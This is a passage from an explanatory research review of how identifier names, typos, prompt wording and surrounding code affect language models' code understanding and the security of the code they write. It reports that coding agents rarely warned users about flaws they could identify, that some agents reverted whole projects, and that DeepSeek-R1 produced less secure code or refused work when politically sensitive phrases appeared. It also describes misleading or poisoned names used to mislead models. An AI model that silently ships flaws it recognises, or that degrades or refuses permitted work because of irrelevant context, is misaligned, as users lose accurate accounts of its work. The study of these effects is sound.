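The placeholder results make this strong evidence that the names misled the models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 scored the same with placeholders as with the original names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost only 0.35 points. These three models could evidently recognise the function without its names, yet they chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time when the names matched it. The cause is mixed for GPT-3.5-turbo, because placeholders alone lowered its score to 81.35%.

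One completion by GPT-3.5-turbo shows how this can look in code. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of some numbers from their mean. With misleading names, and without its type annotations, the model's starting point was:

```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line clearly computes an average, but GPT-3.5-turbo then overwrote `even_count` with the number of even values, counted the odd values, and returned the difference. With placeholders in place of the names, it wrote a correct solution. A single example can't show how often this happens, but a lack of information alone can't easily explain the result.

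Misleading names also affected the summaries. The summaries were still most similar to the correct documentation, but they were more similar to the unrelated program's documentation than to a random description.

Function names appear to have the most influence. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier, summaries got worse by the largest amount if it was the function's name, even though that name appeared only about once per function and parameters appeared about three times. The test does not show whether this is because the name comes at the top or because it usually describes the function's whole purpose.

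### When the code alone gives the answer

A fall in performance on the main tasks is partly reasonable, because people tend to use the same words in a function's name and in its documentation, so the name helps a reader match the two. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control in which a model should not need the name. They asked for a variable's type, such as integer or list, where the surrounding code already determines it. For example, if a program sets `total` to 0 and then only adds whole numbers to it, `total` must be an integer whatever it is called.

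The control covered 317 variables from 217 projects. Each kept its name, received a placeholder, or received a name that usually belongs to a different type. The models picked each variable's type from 15 options. This time, changing the names had almost no effect. Compared with the original names, accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini was most accurate with the misleading names, at 84.9% compared with 82.6% for the originals.

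The control shows that these models do not rely on names alone and can follow the code when a nearby line settles the question. But it was an easier test than the main tasks. It changed only one name at a time, whereas the main tasks changed all the local names at once. Most of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the available evidence and how much from the smaller change.

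Security questions probably resemble the main tasks more closely, since the answer can lie in another file, as it does for `escaped_email`.

### Warnings and training help only partly

If models fail because they do not expect false names, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues showed models examples with altered names and correct answers. They also warned the models that names might have been altered and told them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Several models then wrote better summaries of code with misleading names, and their summaries of normal code hardly changed. No combination of these prompts made the summaries of code with misleading names as good as those of normal code.

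Shen and colleagues instead changed the training data for three smaller models, replacing the names in it with placeholders. They scored the models' summaries from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the real documentation, and even the best models reached only about 20. CodeBERT's score on misleading names rose from 9.84 to 13.83, while its score on original names fell from 19.50 to 18.49. This roughly halved the gap, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. That is a considerable improvement for such a simple change, though Shen and colleagues emphasise that the gap persisted. Mixing normal and renamed training data preserved more of the performance on normal code but helped less against misleading names.

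### Names as a key to memorised answers

Predicting a program's output is a stricter test than summarising the program, because the code and the input fully determine the answer. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tasks using classes from ClassEval, a benchmark with descriptive names such as `MinesweeperGame`, and solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where most variable names are a letter or two long.

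How far summary scores fell without the original names depended on how informative those names had been. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference. Scores for its own summaries of ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, the largest drop among the four models. DeepSeek V3's fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7. In the Minesweeper example, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described the code line by line. On the contest problems, scores fell by about 3 points on average, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. The models seem to have lost a cue to what the code was for. A class that updates numbers in a grid could belong to many games, but a well-known algorithm is recognisable from its structure.

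Le, Pham and colleagues tested how well four models predict a program's output after its identifiers are renamed. They replaced the original names with placeholders, strings of easily confused characters, words from unrelated fields such as medicine, or names that suggest the wrong behaviour. Each model predicted outputs for 37 ClassEval programs and 96 contest solutions. Renaming never changed the correct output, but accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons with the original names. The drops varied widely in size, and a difference of a few points on ClassEval means little because the test used only 37 of its programs.

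On the contest problems, all four models did worst with the easily confused strings. GPT-4o scored 68.7% with them, compared with 75.5% with placeholders, 82.3% with names that suggested the wrong behaviour and 82.9% with the original names. The cause may simply be that the strings are hard to tell apart, as with the scrambled names that Feitelson criticised.

Le, Pham and colleagues suspected that familiar names help models recall answers they saw in training. They changed the programs' inputs so that the outputs should also change, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the contest problems with their original names, GPT-4o did so 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. With misleading names, the counts fell to two and three respectively. DeepSeek V3 never did so on these problems. Memory therefore explains some of the benefit of the original names for some models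 only.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that used the known formula to explain the result of a method called `binomialCoefficient`. After the researchers removed the name, inserted useless code and rearranged the control flow, the model traced the program step by step. The example suggests that a familiar name can change a model's approach, but it does not isolate the effect of the name because the researchers made all three changes together.

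Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, found a clearer difference between the effects of uninformative and misleading names. The two strongest models they tested were small ones that write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading names. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Both models were about as accurate with uninformative names as with the original ones, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. By contrast, the most experienced of the students who did the same tasks scored highest with misleading names.

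The test had only 20 functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and most of the drop in scores occurred in JavaScript. Misleading names lowered the larger model's score from 58% to 38% in JavaScript, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. A few unusually confusing functions could produce this pattern. Given this and the contest results, it is uncertain whether misleading names are generally worse than meaningless ones when a model has to trace a program.

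### Finding code by its meaning

Many of the search tools that find code for an AI model to read use an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search tool then returns the code whose numbers are closest to those of the query.

*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 1,245 pairs of descriptions and functions from real C and C++ projects. Another AI model wrote the descriptions and was told not to include identifier names. The functions appeared with their original names, with placeholders such as `func_a` and `class_d`, or with random names. The table shows how often two commercial models ranked the right function first.

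| Search model and type of code | Original names | Placeholder names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3, standard library only | 81.0% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Voyage-code-3, project's own types | 85.9% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| Voyage-code-3, project's own helper functions | 74.4% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| OpenAI's large text model, standard library only | 71.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| OpenAI's large text model, project's own types | 71.9% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
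| OpenAI's large text model, project's own helper functions | 66.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Renaming identifiers reduces model performance slightly on self-contained functions and very sharply on functions that depend on the rest of a project. These dependent functions contain more names that the project's programmers invented, so renaming removes more information. Voyage-code-3, which specialises in code, lost much less performance than OpenAI's general-purpose model.

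None of the names in CLARC were misleading, so these results measure only the effect of losing informative names. Face/Off also tested misleading names in search. It scored each search 1 if the right function came first, one half if it came second, one third if third, and so on. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 averaged 0.91 with the original names, 0.72 with placeholders and 0.47 with misleading names. At least for search, misleading names did considerably more harm than placeholders.

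Further training on functions with placeholder names had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues trained an older model, CodeT5+, this way. On functions that use a project's own types, its score (on the same scale) rose from 0.16 to 0.39 with placeholder names and from 0.47 to 0.61 with original names. The same training made a stronger model, OASIS, worse with both kinds of names. A gap between original and placeholder names remained in every case.

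### Do current coding agents rely on names?

A coding agent can compensate for unhelpful names by opening more files and running the program. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where the agent has to change the code until a set of tests passes.

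Chen and colleagues placed a translator between the agent and the project. If the project contained a class named `QuerySet`, the agent might see `LedgerSuite` instead, and every other name that included "Query" would change in the same way. The translator also changed file names, the problem description and the agent's commands, so the new names stayed consistent and searches still worked.

Renaming alone reduced the share of solved problems from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT 5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. All three drops were statistically significant. GPT 5.1 also took 63% more actions, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 112% more. None of the three is a current flagship model, but they are far newer than the models in Face/Off.

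Reordering the definitions in a file or rewriting the code near the fault had smaller effects, of at most 3.4 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues applied the renaming to the entire project but made these other changes only in the files or passages that the correct fix involves.

In one Django problem, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 after Chen and colleagues applied all their changes together. It arrived at the same fix both times. In such runs, agents used most of the extra actions to find and read code.

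The most likely reason is that the models could already recall details of these projects, and new names make those details harder to use. Before giving the models any access to the code, Chen and colleagues showed them parts of each problem description and asked experts to judge what the models could recall. For every model, the experts found clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the problems, such as the name of a file that needed changing.

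As a check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that appeared after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the original code and 19 with all the changes, although it needed 8% more actions with the changes. This supports the idea that the changes hurt performance on the older benchmark by making the code less familiar rather than by making the tasks harder. However, the full set of changes reduced this model's successes on that benchmark by about a quarter. A similar drop here would mean only four or five fewer solved problems, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

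Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in two agent programs. They made random changes to the code without altering its behaviour, and ran each agent 40 times on each of 54 problems. Success fell significantly, by at most 6.7 points, in six of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The results show little about the effect of names, because each altered project received three of 14 kinds of change and only one kind renamed variables. About a fifth of the altered projects therefore included any renaming.

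Two other changes planted decoys, such as a method that never runs but has a name from the problem description. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the description and was sidetracked by unused pieces of text that contained it. An agent that searches by keyword can therefore be misled before it reads any relevant code. Other agents noticed the strange code, and one found the change in the project's history and undid it. Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of files with decoys because agents often reverted the whole project.

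Shortening names would reduce the number of tokens a model has to read, but it may also reduce accuracy. In *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, Hrubec and Cito (2026) compressed code before giving it to GPT-5-mini. The input became 42% shorter, and the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved fell by 12 percentage points. Their methods include removing comments and spacing as well as shortening identifiers, so this fall doesn't measure how much the model relies on names.

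### A correct comment beside a wrong name

A model can also understand the code and still write the wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 with two JavaScript programs of just over 100 lines. One simulates forces between points in a diagram, and the other finds the shortest path between two places. In the simulation, the force that pushes points apart was renamed from `repulsion` to `attraction`, and `damping`, which slows the points down, became `amplification`.

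Opus corrected the wrong names in every test on readable code. Guzmán Lorenzo then used an obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read. It hides many of the names in an encoded table, but a reader can recover them with effort. When asked to reconstruct readable code, Opus decoded the table and kept wrong names in all eight standard runs on the simulation and all five on the path-finding program.

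In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the same answer also described the operation correctly. For example, one setting was named `attraction`, but its comment described the strength of the repulsion force. So Opus had not misunderstood the program the way GPT-3.5-turbo misunderstood `even_odd_count`. As with `securelyStoreTokens`, the wrong name is still a hazard wherever it appears without the comment.

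Telling the model to verify the names did not help. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts three times each, and the model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs. The paper presents this as 12 failures of verification, but one of the four prompts was the plain request, so only nine runs included an instruction to check. In three of those nine, the prompt warned that the table might contain deliberately false names.

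Changing the task to writing a new implementation from scratch worked much better. The name `attraction` remained in one of five runs, and `amplification` in none. The path-finding program had correct names in all five runs. A separate check found that the new versions kept the main steps of the original algorithms.

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that Opus may treat reconstruction as a kind of translation, in which it should preserve the source. Keeping `attraction` would then be defensible, since the original file contained that name. This explanation also fits Opus's keeping words unrelated to the program, such as `combustion` for the repulsion force. But when all the false names came from engineering, Opus replaced them in all five runs. Perhaps it recognised that the names all belonged to another subject, although sets of names from other fields gave mixed results.

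This case study covers only two programs, and almost all of its evidence comes from one model. One author designed the material, ran the tests and judged the comments while knowing which names were false. Each test on readable code ran only once, using a version of Claude with tools, while the model had no tools in the repeated tests. The author also runs a website that uses this kind of obfuscation, although the main experiments used separate programs.

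The difference between readable and obfuscated code may also be less sharp than it appears. In a small follow-up, Guzmán Lorenzo gave the now-readable reconstructed code to a fresh copy of Opus and asked it to verify each name. Opus flagged wrong names in two of three runs but did not fully correct the code in any of them.

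## Do ordinary changes in names and style alter the security of AI-written code?

The lower HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified scores after renaming measure whether code works, not whether it is secure. Security could also suffer from changes that programmers make every day, such as misspelling a function name, switching an editor from spaces to tabs, or writing "patients" where another project has "users".

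### One request in seventeen versions

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment on such changes, using a preview version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. The researchers gave Copilot a small Python web application with the body of one function missing. A comment asked for code that removes an email address from all subscriptions in a database and returns the number removed. Copilot offered up to 25 completions, and the analyser CodeQL checked each one for SQL injection. The researchers then tried 16 more versions of the prompt, each with a single change.

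| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known Python programmer as author | 4 of 25 |
| Names the lead researcher as author | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 |
| "Delete" instead of "remove" in the comment | 9 of 25 |
| Comment moved inside the function | 6 of 25 |
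| Comment removed | 13 of 25 |
| Adds the note "fixed" | 9 of 25 |
| Adds the note "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Adds "in a secure manner" to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Database password no longer written in the code | 8 of 25 |
| Database library `postgres` | 6 of 24 |
| Database library `sqlite3` | 9 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |

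Several results were unexpected. The researchers had assumed that the note "fixed" would encourage secure code by resembling comments on repaired functions in open-source projects, but the count rose from six to nine. Mentioning the repaired SQL injection raised it to 12, and asking for the work "in a secure manner" raised it to ten.

Leaving aside the two added functions, 11 of the 14 changes raised the number of vulnerable completions and only one lowered it. It would be odd if nearly every small change really did harm, including a request for secure code, so the control's rate may have been low by chance. Together the 14 versions produced 129 vulnerable completions out of 346, or 37%, compared with 24% for the control. If Copilot's usual rate on this task was closer to 37%, then neither tabs (36%) nor the request for secure code (40%) had an effect.

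The misspelled version still stands out at 57%, although counts this small can vary a lot by chance. It is the only version that changed identifiers throughout the file, but it also changed the comments. Removing the main comment had almost the same effect, so the names may not be the cause.

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of this work with a newer version of Copilot. Across 29 Python scenarios covering 12 types of flaw, the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The study did not repeat any of the prompt variations, so it provides no evidence about the effects of tabs, misspellings or neighbouring functions.

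The control prompt for the variations was a shortened version of a task from the main part of the 2021 work. On the full task, the old Copilot wrote vulnerable code in 8 of 12 suggestions, while the newer version tested in the replication did so in none of 16. Repeating the variations with the newer version might therefore have shown very little. Majdinasab and colleagues point out that the 2021 team removed duplicates by comparing the programs token by token. Suggestions that differed only in a variable name or a comment counted separately, so some of the counts in the table probably include near-copies.

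### What a single wrong letter can do

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested small changes on a much larger scale. They used 108 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, each with one set of tests for whether the code works and another for a particular type of flaw. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 altered versions. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for a similar one. Prompts averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions on average.

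The three models were CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, which are all well behind the current leading models. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to unpack an archive into a given folder. An attacker can put a file in such an archive with a name like `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder and may overwrite something important. With the original prompt, the model wrote a check against this. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", it left the check out. (The original check was imperfect as well. It compares paths letter by letter, so it would let a file through to a neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way.)

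Such reversals occurred in many tasks, but any particular typo was unlikely to cause one. At most positions where the result changed, only a few of the 18 alterations changed it. Sternfeld and colleagues chart the rates for each model and language but give no overall figure. Their main chart counts a task as affected if at least ten alterations, about one in 200 of those tried, changed the result. In Python, many tasks were affected, each by a small share of the alterations, while Go had fewer affected tasks but a large share of the alterations changed the result in each.

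The researchers also conclude that the alterations did more harm than good. This is hard to interpret because they measured harm only on tasks where the original answer was good and improvement only on tasks where it was bad. Suppose a model gives working, secure answers to 25 of 100 tasks, and a typo spoils six of these but fixes six of the other 75. The typo has harmed 24% of the good answers and improved only 8% of the bad ones, yet the model still gives 25 good answers. The three models gave working, secure answers to between 10% and 56% of the original prompts, depending on the language, so this effect could explain some of the imbalance.

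Some differences in the results could also be due to chance. In the main experiment, the software always picked the most probable next token, so repeating the same prompt almost always gave the same result. But when two tokens are nearly tied, any small change to the prompt may change which one is picked, much as a second random draw would. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the software picked tokens with some randomness and gave ten answers per prompt. In every combination of model and language, some alterations still changed the results by more than chance would easily explain.

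These results don't isolate the effect of identifier names. The alterations could affect any token in the prompt, whether it was part of a name, an ordinary word or an example, and the researchers did not analyse names separately. Randomly changing one mention of a name is also not a semantics-preserving renaming, since the other mentions keep the old spelling.

In the example closest to a name change, most alterations to the prompt made the code safer. Qwen3-Coder had to write a function that builds a web address from a user's ID, which the function receives as `user_id`. With the original prompt, the model's code did not check the ID. When the researchers altered the words "user ID" in the description, or the sample ID beside it, most of the alterations led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on its training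 when an essential part of the prompt is damaged.

Explanations of single cases like this are easy to invent and hard to confirm. In another task, Qwen3-Coder had to write code that lists the files in a folder named by the user. When "path" was changed to "LotY" in one sentence of the prompt, the model wrote code that put the user's text into a system command, which would let anyone run their own commands. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the change removed a cue that the text was untrusted, but the altered prompt still described the folder as "user-provided" twice.

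### Can the model's internal state reveal the flaw in advance?

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it computes the next token. Sternfeld and colleagues tested whether these numbers indicate how secure the code will be before the model writes any of it. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden state at the last token of each altered prompt whether the model's code would both work and be secure.

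The probes were evaluated by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a prompt that led to working, secure code than to one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The mean AUC was 0.753 for nine input-handling flaws, where the secure version needs an extra step, such as checking a file path before using it. The mean was 0.674 for nine flaws that come from insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption method or a short key. Scores for individual flaws ranged from 0.584 for one weak form of cryptography to 0.857 for requests that exhaust a computer's resources.

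The difference may arise because an extra check changes the shape of the whole function, so the model may choose whether to include it before writing. A key size is a single number, which the model may choose only when it reaches that point in the code. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this with probes that read the model's hidden states as it writes. They sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently while able to see the scores, which could make the difference look more reliable than it is.

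The probes show that some of the damage is already present when the model finishes reading the prompt. They would be a poor safety check on their own, because even at 0.753 a probe ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. The researchers also trained probes only on tasks where at least 10% of the alterations changed the outcome, which excludes tasks that typos rarely affect.

### Rewording a request and making it vague

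One large experiment suggests that rewording a whole request hardly changes the overall rate of vulnerabilities, even though a typo can turn a secure answer into a vulnerable one. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, from a precise specification to a vague one with contradictions. None of the prompts mentioned security. The researchers then made two more versions of each prompt with the same meaning, one with synonyms and different sentence structures and the other with the requirements in a different order.

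The study tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and counted vulnerabilities only in code that worked. The table gives average rates for three of its eight categories.

| Type of flaw | Clarity | Original wording | Synonyms | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Precise | 13.6% | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| Access control | Contradictory | 49.8% | 49.8% | 53.0% |
| Handling of errors | Precise | 23.1% | 21.1% | 20.9% |
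| Handling of errors | Contradictory | 58.6% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| Injection and similar flaws | Precise | 31.3% | 32.7% | 31.8% |
| Injection and similar flaws | Contradictory | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |

Neither kind of rewording changed any average by more than 5.6 percentage points across the eight categories and four levels. By contrast, access-control flaws more than tripled from the precise prompts to the contradictory ones.

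This is compatible with the results on single typos. A harmless rewording may make some programs vulnerable and others secure without changing the overall share that are vulnerable. A stable average gives little assurance to a programmer who needs one particular function to be secure, but it does suggest that a team would gain little by searching for a safer synonym.

Injection flaws did not become more common as the prompts became less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a precise specification may lead a model to write the code in the most direct way, by joining pieces of text, which is insecure.

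The effect of clarity is also distinct from an effect of style, because a contradictory specification differs in content and a model may have to guess which requirement to drop. The paper's checks on its prompts also inspire limited confidence. It reports strong agreement between the people who judged each prompt's clarity, but according to a note under the table, those figures are placeholders, with the real values to be computed for the final version.

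Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, give much more weight to the form of a request. They started with 150 prompts and used a grammar parser to remove one phrase at a time, such as a condition or an adjective. This gave 4,320 shortened prompts for each of three programming languages. Three open models (Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote the code, and CodeQL checked it.

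In Python, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene. The paper's text describes a fall, but its table shows these increases. In Java, only Athene's rate changed by more than a percentage point, rising from 5.5% to 9.6%. In C, all rates stayed below 2%. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that most removals made no difference to security, but that certain phrases and positions matter a great deal.

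The design makes even the increases hard to trust. A long prompt has more phrases to remove than a short one, so it produces more shortened versions and counts for more in the average. If long prompts tend to describe riskier tasks, the rate rises even when removing a phrase has no effect.

The same problem affects their most dramatic finding, that every Python program by Qwen and Phi-4 was vulnerable when the missing phrase came from a prompt's sixth sentence. Only prompts with at least six sentences can be in this group, and the researchers compared it with all the other shortened prompts instead of the same prompts left intact. They read the result as evidence that late phrases contain security conditions, but it could equally mean that the few very long prompts describe tasks for which these models always write vulnerable code.

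Some phrases surely matter. Deleting "valid" from "accept a valid file name" removes a requirement, so a model that then skips the check has followed its instructions. Changing an identifier normally doesn't change the requirements, so these results provide little evidence about how names affect security.

### Hospital words and political words

Moving a task to another industry changes its vocabulary and usually its identifier names. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) wrote nine neutral Python tasks and adapted each to eight industries, including health care, banking and nuclear power. In the simplest adaptation, they only swapped terms, so "database" might become "patient DB" or "ledger", and renamed functions and parameters to match. The requirements and the example otherwise stayed the same.

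Six models produced code that the researchers could analyse. Static analysis flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 13.2% of those from prompts with industry terms, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fuller prompts, which described the workplace and its purpose, gave 11.4%. No single industry's rate differed clearly from the rate for neutral prompts.

Of the experiments described here, the swap of terms comes closest to testing renaming, but it could have missed a moderate effect. About 80% of the flagged programs had the same flaw, an unsafe way of loading saved data. All 25 programs written from the neutral prompt already had this flaw, so new words could not have made it more common. The analysers never flagged six of the nine types of flaw in any version. The two researchers read 90 programs from these six groups and found 24 vulnerable ones that both analysers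 had missed, including 14 of the 15 programs for displaying a user's text on a web page.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a clearer effect in one model, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had nothing to do with the 50 coding tasks. Each model received every task five times with each of 121 system prompts, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

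Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

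The 27.2% rate appears to be the highest among 120 altered prompts, and picking the highest of many results tends to exaggerate an effect. Another AI model graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 that a person had checked. Its mistakes could distort the comparison if they were more common for some prompts than for others. This is possible because code for a Uyghur website may contain the sensitive words, which could influence the grader too.

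CrowdStrike suggests that training to follow Chinese political rules may have led the model to associate these words with something negative, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

The results of Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran do not contradict this. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but it returned code for only 43% of their prompts, and none of their industries is politically sensitive in China. For any one industry, their test could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, which is larger than any effect CrowdStrike reports. An ordinary change of subject probably has little effect on average, but particular words may affect the security of a particular model's code. CrowdStrike did not test whether a sensitive word has the same effect inside an identifier.

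### Agents copy the code they find

The neighbouring function had the largest effect in the 2021 experiment, and current agents also copy nearby code. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project, one with secure code in related places and one with insecure code.

The more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from five C and C++ projects. In each task, a passage where the original programmers had once made a memory error was removed, and the agent had to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. An answer passed if the project still compiled and an input known to trigger the old error did no harm.

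GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of the time when code elsewhere in the project was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Across five agents, which also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and was never below 25.

In the other experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a folder beside up to five finished ones. They did not need the finished applications, and the prompt did not mention them. Compared with an otherwise empty project, secure applications in the project raised the share of working, secure results by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. The smaller effect makes sense, because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill in a missing part of a C program but can write a separate application without reading the others.

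Insecure neighbouring code had little effect when its flaws were of a type that the new application could not have. The agents therefore seem to have copied specific patterns. If poor code had led them to write less secure code in general, unrelated flaws should also have made the new application less secure.

Sun and colleagues also told the agents to explore how the project organises its code and to follow the same structure and style, an instruction many teams would consider harmless. In the C and C++ projects, this widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39–55 points. A request to follow conventions can therefore affect security even if the conventions are neutral, because an agent may copy a missing check along with the layout.

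A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general request for security each narrowed the gap, but neither closed it. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time when the surrounding code was secure and 68% of the time when it was insecure.

The agents often knew enough to avoid these mistakes. When the researchers asked three of them to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of why it did something is weak evidence by itself, but the experiment had already shown that the surrounding code made the difference. The agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and three of the five agents never did.

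The effect will often be smaller in real projects than in the study. The researchers chose places where closely similar code existed elsewhere, and edited that code so that one pattern was most common. Most projects mix patterns, and many new functions have no closely similar code to copy.

### Do names and layout matter less than the code nearby?

Ordinary changes in names and style probably do alter the security of AI-written code, but less than changes to the surrounding code. Only Pearce and colleagues varied both on the same task. Replacing secure neighbouring code with vulnerable code raised the share of vulnerable completions from 0% to 94%, while none of their changes to wording or layout took it above 57%. The newer experiments also suggest that surrounding code matters more. Using another industry's terms changed the rate by less than one point, compared with 35.4 points for related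 code in C and C++ projects.

The advantage is less clear when the task does not need the nearby code. The gap between secure and insecure nearby code was then 7.8 points on average, not much more than the largest change Wang and colleagues saw from rewording. The two figures also come from different models, tasks and tests.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against names, because nearby vulnerable code contains the mistake the researchers are looking for, while a tab or a misspelling is unrelated to it. A fairer test would use a name that bears directly on the flaw, such as `escaped_email` for unescaped text. None of these experiments included such a name, and none changed only the identifiers in a project and then tested the security of the code an agent wrote there.

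Names can also affect which nearby code agents copy, because agents often search by keyword. Suppose a project has an old, insecure function called `upload_file` and a newer, secure one called `store_document`. If an agent adding an upload page searches for "upload", it will find the old function first and may copy its mistake without opening the secure one.

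## Why would a name change what a model writes?

A name can determine which code an agent reads, as when the agent searches for "upload" and copies the first function it finds. It is harder to explain why a name changes the answer when the rest of the context stays the same. The model may infer something about the project from the name, recall memorised code because of it, imitate the surrounding style, or become less certain because the text is unusual. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each implies something different about which names should matter and when.

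### Inference about the project

Careful software projects differ from careless ones in many ways at once. A team that marks all outside input with a prefix such as `untrusted_` probably also hashes its passwords, which means storing a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the password. A model that has learned such regularities could treat the prefix as a clue to the kind of project it is working in. If z stands for the kind of project, the probability that the model writes a given piece of code is:

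$$p(\text{code} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(\text{code} \mid z, \text{context}) \; p(z \mid \text{context})$$

The vertical bar means "given". For each kind of project, the formula multiplies the probability of the code in that kind of project by the probability that this project is of that kind, then adds up the results.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model initially gives a project a 20% chance of being security-minded. Security-minded projects hash passwords 90% of the time, and others do so 5% of the time. The chance of hashing is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%.

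Now suppose the model reads a prefix that is ten times as common in security-minded projects. The odds that the project is security-minded rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. The chance of hashing becomes 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 66%. This is three times the chance without the prefix, even though the prefix has nothing to do with passwords.

Under this formula, no prefix could raise the chance of hashing above 90%, and a prefix that careless projects use just as often would change nothing. Evidence about the kind of project does not help if both kinds make the same mistake, as may be true of log injection. A second clue of equal strength would raise the chance to 87%, but only if it were independent of the first. Another variable with the same prefix would not be independent, because a team that uses a prefix once tends to use it everywhere.

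The formula is a rule of probability, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test whether a name changes p(z | context), the model's apparent estimate of the kind of project. Recalling or copying code could instead change p(code | z, context), how likely the code is within a given kind of project.

### Do models make such inferences?

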